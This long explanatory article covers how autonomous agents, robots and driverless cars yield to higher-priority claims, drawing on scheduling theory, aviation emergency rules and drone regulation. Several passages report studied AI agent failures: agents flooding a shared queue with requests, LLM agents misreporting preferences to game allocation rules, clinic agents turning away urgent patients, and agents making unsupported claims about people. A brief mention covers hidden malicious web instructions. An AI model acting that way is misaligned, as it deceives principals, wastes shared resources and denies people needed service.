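# How AI agents should give way to other agents' higher-priority claims

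## What it means to yield to a higher-priority claim

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that carries out tasks for someone and chooses the individual steps itself. Such agents increasingly work alongside agents that serve other people, and they compete for resources that only one of them can use at a time, such as a stretch of road, a processor or a slot in a calendar. An agent yields when it delays or gives up its own use of a resource so that another agent can use it first, usually because the other agent's need is more urgent. Much of the difficulty in yielding is determining which need is more urgent.

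Changi General Hospital in Singapore has tried out robots from several manufacturers that share lifts. Its *Driving automation in and beyond healthcare* describes a telepresence robot that pauses at the lift lobby and lets a robot of another make come out before going in. If two robots need to enter at the same moment, the hospital's *Robotics Middleware for Healthcare (RoMi-H)*, a specification for connecting robots to lifts and doors, uses priority levels to decide which goes first, so an urgent medicine delivery overrides a drinks delivery.

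Each robot's request to use the lift now, ahead of the other, is a *claim*. A claim's *urgency* is the loss from each further minute of waiting, which is high for the medicine and close to nothing for the drinks. Its *priority* is the rank that some rule gives it, which can differ from its urgency. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (Siwek and Świetlicka, 2026) reproduces a photograph of service lifts at Danbury Hospital in Connecticut with the sign "Robot Has Priority". Taken literally, the sign puts a robot carrying clean linen ahead of a nurse in a hurry.

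The drinks robot yields if it waits in the lobby. Making it leave a lift it is already in is *preemption*, which means taking a resource away from an agent that is already using it. Changi's specification requires this in a Code Blue, the hospital call for a patient in cardiac arrest or similar danger. A robot in a lift must then leave it and drive to a set place outside. Many systems have priority without preemption. Kubernetes, which shares a group of computers among many programs, allows priority with or without it. According to its manual page *Pod Priority and Preemption*, a high-priority program normally evicts lower-priority ones when space runs out, but its owner can choose a setting that moves it up the queue to wait for free space instead.

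An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for. If the hospital runs both robots, they have the same principal. If a catering firm runs the drinks robot, they have different principals, and the catering firm has no particular stake in the medicine.

### The order that loses least

An agent loses something by yielding, but the argument for doing so is that the group can save more than that agent loses, sometimes much more. Suppose job A, the drinks round, needs the lift for 10 minutes and loses 1 unit for every minute it waits. Job B, the medicine, needs the lift for 2 minutes and loses 20 units a minute. If A goes first, B waits 10 minutes and loses 200 units. If B goes first, A waits 2 minutes and loses 2 units.

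The general rule is to serve first the claim with the highest waiting cost per minute divided by its duration. For A that ratio is 1/10, or 0.1. For B it is 20/2, or 10. W. E. Smith published the rule in the 1950s, and it usually goes by the name of Smith's rule. Lenstra and Shmoys (2020), in *Elements of Scheduling*, a collection of textbook chapters, include a proof short enough to give here. Write $w$ for a claim's cost per minute and $p$ for its duration. Take two neighbours in the queue, with $i$ just ahead of $j$, and swap them. Nobody else notices, because the pair fills the same stretch of time either way. Claim $j$ no longer waits for $i$, which saves $w_j p_i$. Claim $i$ now waits for $j$, which costs $w_i p_j$. The swap pays whenever

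$$w_j p_i > w_i p_j, \quad \text{that is, whenever} \quad \frac{w_j}{p_j} > \frac{w_i}{p_i}.$$

Any queue that is out of ratio order contains at least one pair like this, so it cannot be the cheapest queue. (The textbook adds up costs until each job is finished, rather than until it starts. That adds the same fixed amount to every order, 50 units in the lift example, and leaves the best order unchanged.)

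Because Smith's rule divides by duration, it does not always put the more urgent claim first. Suppose one claim loses 20 for each minute it waits and needs the lift for an hour, while another loses 1 a minute and needs it for one minute. Serving the urgent claim first loses 60, because the short one waits an hour, while serving the short claim first loses only 20. A rule of "most urgent first" therefore sometimes produces a larger loss than Smith's.

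Real systems can follow the same logic without using the formula. Changi General Hospital's slides *Robotics Middleware for Healthcare (RoMi-H)* (2021), which share their title with the specification, explain how two robot fleets resolve a clash between their routes. Each fleet proposes its preferred route, then answers the other's proposals with routes it could still take. A third-party judge, which is software that belongs to neither fleet, then picks the combination with the lowest penalty. The penalty can be the sum of all delays, each weighted by the importance of its task.

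When no agent yields, the harm can go beyond serving claims in a poor order. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), AI agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that requested service 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117.

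### Where the rule stops working

Smith's rule assumes that every claim is present at the start. Lenstra and Shmoys explain that preemption then gains nothing, because the right order never needs correcting. Preemption can help when claims arrive over time. Suppose the medicine robot arrives one minute after the drinks robot has taken the lift. If the medicine robot has to let it finish, the medicine robot waits 9 minutes and loses 180. If the drinks robot gets out and can later carry on where it stopped, it finishes 2 minutes late and loses 2.

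The rule also assumes that each minute of waiting does as much harm as the last. Many emergencies have a deadline instead. Suppose delaying the medicine does no harm until minute 15 and great harm after that. Then the drinks can go first without harm, because the medicine will be finished with the lift by minute 12. If the agent carrying the drinks gave way here, it would lose 2 units for no benefit.

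A third assumption is that there is only one resource. With several identical lifts, the same ordering can produce a total up to $(1+\sqrt{2})/2$, or about 1.21, times the best possible. *The Exact Robustness of Smith's Rule with Predicted Processing Times* (Ayalon and Cohen, 2026) starts from this classical result. More lifts are still better than fewer, because yielding decides who waits but doesn't remove the waiting caused by too few lifts. In one scenario of Siwek and Świetlicka's hospital simulation, raising the lift capacity from two to four cut the share of late deliveries by human porters from 55% to 3%.

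The rule needs a duration and a cost per minute for every claim. *Scheduling Jobs with Stochastic Holding Costs* (2021) notes that when durations are random, the rule still gives the lowest cost on average, provided the scheduler knows the average durations and the costs. Wrong estimates do more harm, but the harm is limited. Ayalon and Cohen prove that if true durations can exceed the estimates by up to a factor $\alpha$, the total cost on a single machine is at most $\sqrt{\alpha}$ times the best possible. Durations up to four times their estimates can therefore at most double the cost. The same limit holds if the scheduler misjudges costs per minute by up to a factor $\alpha$, because the total is a sum of products of one claim's duration and another's cost per minute, so the two quantities affect it symmetrically.

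### When only the claimant knows

That limit is reassuring about honest mistakes, but a claimant who gains by exaggerating has no reason to stop at a factor of four. If the drinks robot reports a loss of 1,000 a minute, its ratio rises from 0.1 to 100, it goes ahead of the medicine, and the 200 units of loss return. If both robots report the same enormous figure, urgency no longer affects the comparison and the rule sorts claims only by length.

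Urgency is usually *private information*, something only the claimant knows. This does little harm when every agent has the same principal, because a hospital that runs both robots bears both losses and gains nothing by deceiving itself. With two principals, the catering firm bears the loss of 2 units and the hospital avoids the loss of 200. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts deployments by who governs the agents. In the simplest, one organisation governs all the agents and can impose an order on them. In others, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, and each loses the power to act alone. Open environments have no central authority.

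In a single allocation with no payments, a cleverer rule can do almost nothing to make claimants tell the truth. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) draws on a theorem that Hylland published in 1980. It covers rules under which honesty is always each user's best policy and no outcome is chosen if another would be better for one user and worse for none. When there are at least three possible outcomes, the only such rule is a lottery that draws a user at random and grants that user's wish. The intuition is that any attempt to favour the urgent leads everyone to report the highest urgency they can. In the lift example, tossing a coin leads to an average loss of 101 units, against 2 for the right order.

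Elokda and colleagues see two ways to discourage users from overclaiming priority, payment and repetition. A user who gives way today may need priority tomorrow, so even a selfish user has a reason to claim it sparingly. They also raise a deeper problem, which would remain even if every user were honest. It is not obvious that one person's urgency can be measured on another's scale, yet the worked example adds the caterer's units to the hospital's as if they were the same.

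Software agents exploit a rule that rewards exaggeration. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested agents built on large language models in procedures that assign places based on participants' reported preferences. In one procedure, where a false report can win a better place, agents that could see everyone's preferences misreported their own, and more of them gained than lost. In two others, where lying cannot help, they mostly told the truth. In a fourth, which can be manipulated but is harder to manipulate well, false reports often left the agent worse off.

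Agents that serve different principals can prioritize work badly even when none of them lies. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) describes an experiment in which four users each had one fault to fix in shared software before a release deadline, with too little testing capacity for all four. When a single agent served everybody, the order in which it finished the fixes matched their order of value in 97 to 100% of pairs. When each user had a separate agent, the match fell to between 19 and 49%, even though the agents could talk to each other. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 closed this gap once they knew the release manager's order of priority, which gave them the shared ranking they had lacked.

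### The steps of the task

An agent that yields well, or the system around it, has five things to do, roughly in this order.

1. Rank the claims. Somebody has to decide in advance that medicine goes before drinks, and what goes before medicine.
2. Recognise a higher claim when one arrives. A driverless car has to pick out an ambulance in traffic. In a simulated clinic that Paliskara and colleagues built, the facts that made a patient urgent sometimes came in over two to five separate calls. Among the patients whom agents based on the model Claude Sonnet 5 then failed to book in time, only 47% ever had all their facts in one agent's hands.
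3. Check the claim, for instance by asking for a *credential*, a signed digital document stating what its holder is and which requests it may make.
4. Allocate the resource, by preemption if need be. At Changi the control software switches the lift from passenger mode to robot mode, calls it, and directs the robot in. Kubernetes by default gives an evicted program 30 seconds to wind up its work.
5. Restore normal service. The lift goes back to passenger mode and the robot resumes its errand. The clinic test counted a booking as a success only if the patient who had lost an appointment to the emergency also got a new one.

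### Two opposite failures

An agent can get this wrong by refusing a real emergency, as the clinic agents often did. The calendar was full, so an urgent patient could get a same-day appointment only if an agent moved a routine one. Sonnet 5's agents instead gave 53% of the patients they missed a place on a waiting list, self-care advice or a referral to the emergency department, and 78% when the facts came in piecemeal. Opus 5's agents more often booked the patient for a later day. Missing information explains only part of this, because in 80% of the piecemeal cases that Opus 5's agents missed, some agent had every relevant fact by the end. A set of instructions that included a ban on passing urgent patients off to any alternative raised success from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5.

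Success in that test, though, meant booking urgent patients and rebooking the people they displaced. The test did not directly penalise an agent for the opposite failure of giving way to a false or trivial claim, such as by moving a routine appointment for a caller who only sounded urgent. The Kubernetes documentation warns administrators that a malicious user can give programs the highest priority and push other people's off the machines, and that an ordinary user can do the same by mistakenly setting a priority too high. Language-model agents can also introduce false claims without malice. When Paliskara and colleagues had personal assistants arrange group orders and bookings, a model acting as judge found unsupported claims about a person in 58% of Opus 5's team runs and 53% of Sonnet 5's. The count covers all such claims, not only those about urgency.

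Guarding against one failure tends to make the other more likely. Suppose the drinks robot in the lift example cannot check whether the medicine is real. Yielding loses it 2 units either way, while refusing loses the group 200 if the claim is genuine and nothing if it is false. The robot should therefore yield whenever the chance that the claim is genuine exceeds 1%, which is almost always. But that chance depends on the robot's policy. Once other agents learn that a claim with little more than a 1% chance of being genuine is enough to get the lift, more of them will make false claims, and the drinks robot may never leave the lobby, even though it is right to yield each time. This is called *starvation*, where a low-priority claim waits indefinitely because higher-priority ones keep arriving.

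## Setting the order of priority among claims

Smith's rule needs a figure for how much is lost each minute a claim waits, and hardly anyone who runs a runway, a telephone network or a hospital lift has one. They instead use a rule, written in advance, that ranks claims by something easier to observe. The usual grounds are the harm that delay would cause, the claimant's legal role, an agreement with the resource's owner, payment, and whose turn it is.

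### Grounds for going first

Most of the other grounds for priority are proxies for harm from delay. As the hospital lift example shows, total harm is lowest when agents give way to the claim that would suffer most from waiting. Claimants can exaggerate, but ranking claims by harm causes a problem even when every claim is true, because an agent that plans badly is often in a real hurry. Suppose one courier firm sends its robots out late every morning. By eleven, each of them has an urgent delivery, and a rule that considers only harm gives that firm the lift day after day, ahead of firms whose robots left on time. Each decision minimizes harm that day, but the repeated decisions reward the firm for sending its robots out late.

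A rule based on legal role ranks a claim by who is making it, which is usually quicker to establish than how urgent it is. Road rules for ambulances work this way, as does much of the priority list in FAA's *General Control*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's rulebook for air traffic controllers. Controllers give priority to air ambulances, presidential aircraft, search and rescue flights, air-defence interceptors and the planes that test navigation equipment, among others.

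Problems start when a claimant's role does not match its need. Controllers in Winnipeg handle many medical flights to remote northern communities. According to IFATCA's *Harmonisation of Medical Flight Statuses in Air Traffic Management* (2026), a working paper from the international federation of controllers' associations, some operators there file every flight as MEDEVAC, the label for a life-critical evacuation, even routine transfers and repositioning flights. Controllers then have to work out which flights are really urgent, and the label may become less effective for those flights.

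An owner can also agree to give someone priority. A hospital might reserve a lift for its linen contractor from seven to eight each morning. Both sides accept the terms, everyone can plan around them, and nobody has to argue over who goes first. But the agreement covers only what the two parties foresaw. If a patient on a stretcher needs the lift at ten past seven, the linen still goes first under the contract, even though the patient never agreed to it.

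A claimant's willingness to pay to go first is some evidence that going first matters, and the money can compensate whoever waits. But payment ranks claims badly when wealth differs more than need does, since a rich traveller on a trivial errand can outbid a poor patient who needs a prescription. Some designs, including some for drone flights, instead give claimants equal allowances of tokens to try to remove that bias.

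Serving claims in order of arrival requires no information about urgency, so agents gain nothing by exaggerating it. No claim waits forever, as long as the resource can keep up with demand. "First come, first served" is the FAA's default for air traffic, although Flying's *First Come, First Served* lists many things that override it in practice, including aircraft speed, weather and the departure times that flow-control programmes assign. The rule works badly when a robot carrying drinks arrives just before one carrying medicine, because the drinks go first. It also favours whoever asks earliest or most often, and software can ask very often, as the agents in Anthropic's job-queue experiment did.

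### Strict tiers and weighted ranks

After choosing the grounds for ranking claims, designers still have to decide how much a higher rank should count. Under *strict tiers*, a higher claim beats any number of lower ones. Under *weighted ranks*, each claim has a number and the numbers are added, so many lower claims can together outweigh one higher claim.

Suppose a narrow air corridor can take either one hospital drone or a convoy of parcel drones in the next five minutes, and the other has to wait. The hospital drone loses 30 units for each minute it waits, and each parcel drone loses 1.

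| Parcel drones | Loss if the hospital drone goes first | Loss if the parcels go first | Strict tiers choose | Weighted ranks choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 150 | Hospital drone | Hospital drone |
| 40 | 200 | 150 | Hospital drone | Parcels |
| 100 | 500 | 150 | Hospital drone | Parcels |

The two methods give different results when there are more than 30 parcel drones. If the weights are accurate, the loss under strict tiers is 50 units greater with 40 parcel drones and 350 units greater with 100.

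Strict tiers are equivalent to weights that lie very far apart. If at most $n$ lower claims ever wait at once, then giving the tiers, from the bottom up, the weights

$$1,\quad (n+1),\quad (n+1)^2,\quad (n+1)^3, \ldots$$

makes one claim outweigh any possible crowd below it. With $n = 40$, three tiers need weights of 1, 41 and 1,681. Jover, Bermúdez and Casado (2022), in *Priority-Aware Conflict Resolution for U-Space*, sort drone flights into eight classes, from air ambulances and rescue at the top to leisure and sport at the bottom. Eight strict tiers with 40 lower claims would put the top weight at $41^7$, or about 195 billion. Nobody believes that delaying an air ambulance by a minute is as bad as delaying 195 billion hobby flights by a minute. Read as a statement about value, strict tiers are hard to defend.

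Strict tiers have practical merits, though. Nobody has to assign a numerical value to a life and defend it to a parcel company. Many low-priority claims also can't add up to outrank a high-priority one. In the corridor example, an operator under weighted ranks could beat the hospital drone by splitting one delivery into 31 small flights, but under strict tiers the extra flights wouldn't help. Weighted ranks also need a common scale for different people's losses, which, as Elokda and colleagues pointed out, may not exist.

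The drawback is that a claim's exact size stops mattering once it is in the top tier. A hospital drone that would lose nothing by waiting still stops the convoy. Moving up a tier becomes very valuable, so operators have a reason to describe their flights as belonging to the next tier up, and flights in the lower tiers wait a lot. In the traffic mix that Jover and colleagues list, half of all flights are ordinary transport, in the sixth class, and 35% belong to the five classes above. Leisure flights rank below 95% of the traffic.

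Strict priority makes most sense for a small top tier that is hard to enter on false pretences, with lower claims weighed against each other. Aviation roughly follows this pattern. An aircraft in distress has the right of way over all other traffic. Further down the FAA's list, controllers give some flights, such as those that have had to divert, priority handling only "if able", and they are to use good judgment throughout.

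### Distress, urgency and the word "priority"

Pilots have two standard emergency signals, "mayday" for distress and "pan-pan" for urgency. *Distress and Urgency Procedures* (2015), part of the FAA's manual for pilots, gives distress messages absolute priority on the radio, and everyone else must stay silent after a "mayday". Urgency messages have priority over everything except distress messages.

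Both signals existed when Avianca Flight 52 from Colombia ran out of fuel near New York on 25 January 1990, but the crew used neither. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Avianca, the Airline of Columbia, Boeing 707-321B, HK 2016, Fuel Exhaustion* (1991), traces how a real emergency reached controllers as a routine request.

Bad weather had slowed arrivals at Kennedy Airport, and controllers kept the plane circling at three places for a total of 1 hour 17 minutes. At about 20:45, after learning of another delay, the first officer radioed, "I think we need priority". The controller asked how long the plane could wait and which alternate airport it had. The first officer said it could hold for five minutes, and that the alternate was Boston but the plane could no longer get there because "we run out of fuel now."

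A second controller, who was listening in order to help, had started telephoning the next control unit and missed the sentence about Boston. This controller told the next unit only that the flight could hold for five more minutes, and did not pass on the word "priority". The next unit accepted the plane within seconds and handled it like any other, even sending it in a full circle to keep its distance from other traffic.

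Both sides now thought the crew had got what it asked for. The two controllers believed the crew had wanted to leave the holding pattern within five minutes. More than twenty minutes later, the flight engineer remarked in the cockpit, "They are giving us priority."

The plane missed its first landing at about 21:23, in strong and shifting wind. The captain told the first officer to say they were in an emergency. The first officer read back a heading to the tower and added that they were running out of fuel, but did not use the word "emergency". A controller then proposed taking the plane 15 miles out before turning it back, and asked whether that was fine "with you and your fuel". The first officer replied, "I guess so". The engines began to fail about six minutes later, and 73 of the 158 people aboard died.

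The NTSB found that the probable cause was the crew's poor fuel management and failure to communicate an emergency. It found that the controllers had acted properly, given what they had heard, but it listed the lack of standard, understandable terms for low fuel as a contributing factor. Boeing had advised crews in its bulletins to request "priority handling" when very low on fuel. An Avianca captain testified that the airline's instructors, whom Boeing had trained, thought "priority" and "emergency" meant the same thing to controllers. *New Disclosure Avianca Crash* (1990), a press report from the hearings, says a captain testified that the airline had not trained crews to use specific words when asking for priority. The controllers testified that "mayday", "pan-pan" or "emergency" would get an immediate response, while "priority" required nothing specific of them. Yet their own handbook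 defined priority as precedence by order of urgency or importance, and the NTSB was troubled that they had attached so little significance to the word.

The crew had a claim of the highest urgency but expressed it in a word that had no fixed rank. An agent that sends "high priority" to a stranger's scheduler can fail in the same way. The NTSB proposed tying words to measurable states. For example, "emergency low fuel" could mean that 20 minutes of fuel remain. The investigators also considered whether pilots avoid declaring an emergency because they would have to write a report. FAA officials confirmed that a report was required but said that no pilot would face unwarranted action for declaring an emergency.

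Today's fuel calls follow the NTSB's approach. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's notice *Protecting Final Reserve Fuel and The Minimum Fuel Declaration* (2023) sets out three steps, all of which refer to the *final reserve*, the fuel a flight plans to have left when it lands.

| Step | When the pilot takes it | What the controller owes |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about delays | Unexpected events may use up the fuel for reaching an alternate airport, or part of the final reserve | An estimate of the delay |
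| Declare "minimum fuel" | The flight is committed to one airport, and any change to its clearance may cut into the final reserve | The expected delay or the distance left to fly, but no priority |
| Declare "mayday fuel" | The pilot calculates that the plane will land with less than the final reserve | Emergency treatment, according to the pilot's intentions and the traffic |

The middle step is unusual because it warns that a claim may follow but is not yet a claim. It lets a controller avoid creating an emergency without having to delay anyone else. US practice is similar. FAA's *Pilot/Controller Roles and Responsibilities* tells pilots that a minimum-fuel advisory implies no need for traffic priority, and that a pilot who needs priority should declare an emergency and report the remaining fuel in minutes. Controllers must pass the advisory on to whichever unit takes over the flight, a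 step that failed in 1990.

Clear definitions haven't removed the confusion over "minimum fuel". Avianca's route manual already contained the American wording, including the statement that the term gives a flight no priority. ICAO, the international civil aviation body, adopted the term in 2012, but the UK regulator still finds from incident reports that crews and controllers frequently misunderstand and misuse it.

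### Drones, medical flights and telephones

The European Union's ranking for drones is much shorter. It applies in "U-space", airspace where drones may fly only with the support of certified companies that authorise each flight. Under Article 10 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664* (2021), an operator files a request before every flight, and the company accepts it if the route does not cross another authorised flight's route at the same time. Drones on "special operations" have priority, and the company handles requests of equal priority in the order they arrive.

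The regulation takes its definition of special operations from *Exemptions for special operations*, an article in the EU's general rules of the air. The article lists police and customs missions, traffic surveillance and pursuit, environmental control by public authorities, search and rescue, medical flights, evacuations, firefighting, and flights that need exemptions for the security of heads of state and similar officials.

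This creates two strict tiers based on legal role, and within each tier the first flight filed goes first. An environmental patrol and a drone carrying a defibrillator share a tier, so the patrol goes first if its operator filed first. Among commercial flights, a company that knows its routes a day ahead goes before one that receives an order twenty minutes before take-off, whatever the parcels contain. The eight classes of Jover and colleagues would avoid the first result, because air ambulances are in class 1, hospital transport in class 2 and the police in class 3. The classes would do less about the second, because half the traffic would still share one class.

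Aircraft with people on board rank above both tiers. The companies must keep checking drone operators' authorisations against crewed traffic, particularly any aircraft in an emergency, and change or withdraw them as needed, even after the drone has taken off.

Medical flights in crewed aviation show that a finer priority scale helps only if people use it. ICAO has two labels, MEDEVAC for life-critical evacuations and HOSP for other flights that medical authorities declare. For landing, its procedures put aircraft that must come down for safety reasons first, then hospital aircraft and those carrying patients in urgent need, then search and rescue. IFATCA surveyed controllers and received 45 answers from 11 national associations. About 87% put emergencies first and medical flights next, but around 40% either draw no clear distinction between the two medical labels or work where HOSP is rare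 or absent. These percentages are rough because the sample was small and self-selected. It is still plausible, as the survey describes, that operators file under the higher label when the lower one doesn't reliably get them priority, which leaves only two levels in practice, urgent and routine.

Emergency telephone services have tried grading the call and grading the caller. The US government's older precedence system has four grades for calls and messages: flash, immediate, priority and routine. Users choose the grade themselves but must not choose a higher one than circumstances require, and calls of the same grade are handled in the order received. The system relies on users' restraint, which may be reasonable when the users are officials whose superiors can discipline them.

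The Wireless Priority Service, which helps US officials and emergency workers get mobile calls through when networks are full, assigns five priority levels by job. National leaders and policy makers come first, followed by disaster response and military command, then commanders in public health, safety and law enforcement, then utilities and public welfare, then disaster recovery. The level comes with the subscription, so a caller can't exaggerate the urgency of a single call to raise its priority. But a leader's call about a press conference also ranks above a fire commander's call for more water. The choice between ranking claims by role and ranking them by declared urgency depends on whether false urgency or a mismatch between role and urgency would do more damage.

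### Who sets the order

Who sets each of these rankings affects the result. The law can bind strangers without negotiation, but it is slow to change and tends to be coarse, as the two drone tiers are. The owner of a resource knows its capacity and can see all the claims together, but also favours some claimants, such as the customer who pays most. A principal knows what its own errand is worth, but has an incentive to rank it high. The agent on the spot has the most current information, but is the easiest party to deceive. If an agent misjudges what counts as urgent, thousands of copies of it may make the same mistake.

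In aviation, regulators set what each call entitles a pilot to, the pilot decides which call to make, and the controller arranges the traffic. Under the US rules that the NTSB cites, controllers must also give maximum assistance when a pilot declares an emergency or when they determine that one exists. A controller could therefore have treated Flight 52 as an emergency even though its crew had not declared one. Designers of agents could copy this arrangement by letting a claimant's label set the starting rank and allowing whoever receives the claim to raise it based on the evidence.

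### The agent's duty to its principal

An agent that gives way uses up something that belongs to its principal, as the drinks robot uses up the caterer's time. Deciding whether to yield is difficult only when the law doesn't require it and the caterer hasn't told the robot what to do.

If two agents at a lift door are loyal only to their own principals, they can settle who goes first only by chance or obstinacy, and either can leave the medicine waiting. There is a decent argument for such loyalty, because a principal can't supervise every step and will not rely on an agent that gives away its time whenever a stranger seems to need it more, and the stranger has an agent too. But human employees don't behave this way. A delivery driver who holds a door for a stretcher doesn't ring the office first, because the delay is trivial, the need is obvious, and any reasonable employer would agree.

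That suggests testing whether the principal would consent if it knew the facts. The test works well for small sacrifices, but less well if the caterer would lose 500 units by yielding, perhaps through a lost contract, and the hospital would save 600. The group still gains 100, yet a reasonable caterer might refuse without compensation. If there is time, the agent then has good reason to ask its principal or whoever runs the lift. A principal could also set in advance how large a loss the agent may accept without asking.

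AI developers' published documents on model behaviour deal with part of this, mainly whose instructions count. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* names three kinds of principal for the company's model Claude: Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and the end users. The constitution itself, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), describes intended values and behaviour, and Anthropic uses it in training. *Claude's constitution is an excellent guide for humans too* reproduces a passage about AI agents that are not principals. Under this passage, Claude should be courteous to them if they are courteous in return, need not follow their instructions, and should judge from context how to treat them.

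OpenAI's equivalent is a "chain of command", which the company's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as a framework for deciding which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. In the first version, according to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, tools ranked below users, and the model was to treat instructions inside quoted text, files and tool outputs as information by default. The October 2025 *Model Spec* lists being misled by a third party, for example through malicious instructions hidden in a website, among the ways a model can come to pursue the wrong objective.

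An agent deciding whether to yield needs to distinguish instructions from information. Suppose the medicine robot sends the drinks robot the message "Leave the lift, a patient needs this drug now." The order has no authority because it comes from a stranger, but the information about the patient may be decisive, because the drinks robot's principal would probably want it to take that need into account. If the drinks robot obeyed simply because it was told to leave, anybody could command it, and if it ignored the whole message for that reason, it would be refusing a claim it had never considered.

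These passages leave open how much of its principal's time or money a model may give up for a stranger. OpenAI wants agents that fill in missing details themselves to control their real-world side effects carefully, and delaying somebody's medicine is surely one. The warning about third parties is a reason for caution about giving way, since inventing an emergency is an obvious way to mislead an agent. Courtesy, in Anthropic's passage, could mean anything from refusing politely to giving up the lift. Until a developer, operator or user supplies a ranking, the agent has to make one up on the spot.

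## Emergency-vehicle rules and how driverless cars follow them

On public roads, the law gives an ambulance on an emergency call priority over almost everyone else, so an agent doesn't have to devise its own ranking. But the law is brief, and human drivers work out for themselves much of what it doesn't cover. Driverless cars have to do the same, and by 2026 they had got in the way of enough ambulances and fire crews that regulators were setting deadlines for moving the cars.

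### The siren rule, part by part

California's Vehicle Code is useful to examine because many of the known incidents happened on California's streets. Section 21806, which Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024) reproduces, applies when an "authorized emergency vehicle" approaches. The code defines that term elsewhere with a list that includes police cars, fire engines and ambulances. For the section to apply, the vehicle must also be sounding a siren and showing at least one red light that is visible from 1,000 feet ahead in normal conditions.

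Emergency driving privileges also depend on the purpose of the trip. CHP's *Code 3 Driving* (2025), a chapter of the California Highway Patrol's guide for officers, reserves emergency driving for situations such as a threat to life, a serious crime in progress or a rescue. Officers may drive this way to a fire but not back from one, and an officer driving to lunch has to stop at red lights. These conditions reduce a problem with the Wireless Priority Service, which ranks calls by the caller's job alone and so can give priority to someone with no urgent need.

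The siren also makes the claim public. Officers may run a red light or exceed the speed limit only while they display a red warning lamp and sound the siren as reasonably necessary, so people nearby can witness them using the privilege.

Other drivers have a much simpler job. They must immediately drive to the right-hand edge of the road, clear of any junction, and stop there until the emergency vehicle has passed. A driver in a lane reserved for certain vehicles must leave it as soon as it is reasonably safe to do so. Streetcars must stop clear of junctions, and pedestrians must go to the nearest kerb or other safe place. A traffic officer's directions override all these rules. This is a system of strict tiers, in which one ambulance goes ahead of any number of commuters and nobody has to estimate how ill the patient is. Because everyone moves the same way, the ambulance driver can also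 predict where the gap will open.

Ambulance drivers must still be prepared for other drivers not to make way. The CHP guide warns officers that lights and sirens do not guarantee the right of way, and that the law requires "due regard" for everyone's safety even when others ought to yield. Officers fail the guide's test of due regard if they break a law or an agency rule and the breach causes death, injury or damage. This duty protects people when a driver misses the siren, because an officer who was prepared to stop loses a few seconds and nobody gets hurt.

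Officers who drive without due regard risk civil and criminal liability, and the public body that employs them can be liable for their negligence. Officers who show due regard on an emergency call are not liable for civil damages. Drivers who impede an emergency response can be fined and even jailed.

A lot of this depends on human judgement. The code sets no distance for an "immediate approach" and assumes there is room at the right-hand edge. Suppose a driver is first in the queue at a red light, with parked cars to the right and an ambulance directly behind. The driver can stay put and block the ambulance, or edge forward into the junction that the rule says to keep clear. A sensible person would probably edge forward after checking for cross traffic.

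Emergency drivers use judgement to deal with other drivers' unpredictable reactions. The CHP guide lists what other drivers may do when they notice a siren: brake in a panic, turn or change lanes suddenly, accelerate, or fail to respond at all. It advises officers to give people time to react and to avoid passing on the right, where a driver who reacts late may turn into them. At junctions, where the risk of a crash is greatest, officers should check one lane at a time and make eye contact with drivers who seem to be yielding, which is impossible when the other car is driverless.

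### From siren to kerb

Driverless cars have to follow the same code. Before deploying them in California, a company must certify that it designed its driving system to detect and respond to road situations as the Vehicle Code requires, except where safety requires otherwise. This rule is in *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a regulation that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in April 2026. Detecting and responding correctly takes five steps and is harder than certifying the design.

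The car first has to detect the emergency vehicle early enough. Suppose the car is travelling at speed $v_c$ and an ambulance is coming up behind at speed $v_e$. If the car can first detect the ambulance at distance $d$, it can get clear in time only if, roughly,

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{choose}} + t_{\text{move}} \le \frac{d}{v_e - v_c}.$$

The left side is the time the car takes to recognise the ambulance, choose a place and get there. With 1,000 feet of warning, a car doing 30 mph has about 34 seconds if the ambulance is doing 50 mph. With the same warning, a stationary car has about 11 seconds if the ambulance is doing 60 mph. If a building hides an ambulance doing 40 mph until it is 200 feet away, a stationary car has 3.4 seconds.

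Microphones can give a car more warning than cameras because a siren carries around corners, but the sound doesn't reliably show where the emergency vehicle is. According to the CHP guide, buildings block and deflect the sound, trees absorb it, and traffic noise covers it. Lights show the vehicle's direction better, but they often come into view late, are weaker in fog, rain and snow, and can be hard to pick out among a city's other lights. A car therefore needs both microphones and cameras, and it has to act on the siren before it sees the emergency vehicle.

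The second step is to infer where the emergency vehicle is going. CHP teaches officers to keep near the centre of the road, so a car at the right-hand edge is normally out of the way. But officers sometimes use the oncoming lanes, and a siren in a side street may belong to a vehicle that will cross the car's road, turn towards the car or turn away from it. There may also be a second emergency vehicle, and the guide warns officers that their own siren can drown out another one. The same may well be true for a car's microphones.

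The car then needs a place to stop that is on the right, clear of junctions and within reach before the ambulance arrives. It should also avoid any place the emergency crew needs, though section 21806 does not mention this. A gap outside a burning house could satisfy the section but be a bad place to stop, because the fire engine has to park there.

Moving to the right for an emergency vehicle is ordinary driving in unusually erratic traffic. *14 Things You Should Do When an Emergency Vehicle Approaches*, the Los Angeles Fire Department's advice to drivers, recommends slowing down, signalling quickly and avoiding abrupt manoeuvres. When the car is driverless, an early signal and a steady move to the right also show the ambulance driver what it is doing, as eye contact would between human drivers.

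Finally, the car has to decide when to start again. No one sends an all-clear, so it has to judge that the emergency vehicle has passed and that no other is following. If a second engine is coming, the car may get in its way by pulling out too soon or by waiting too long. LAFD advises staying at least 300 feet behind any emergency vehicle with its lights or siren on, and expecting it to turn or stop suddenly near its destination. Traffic signals that turn green for ambulances, and cars trained to open a corridor together, could make these steps easier, but a car can't rely on either.

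### Emergency scenes and harmful stops

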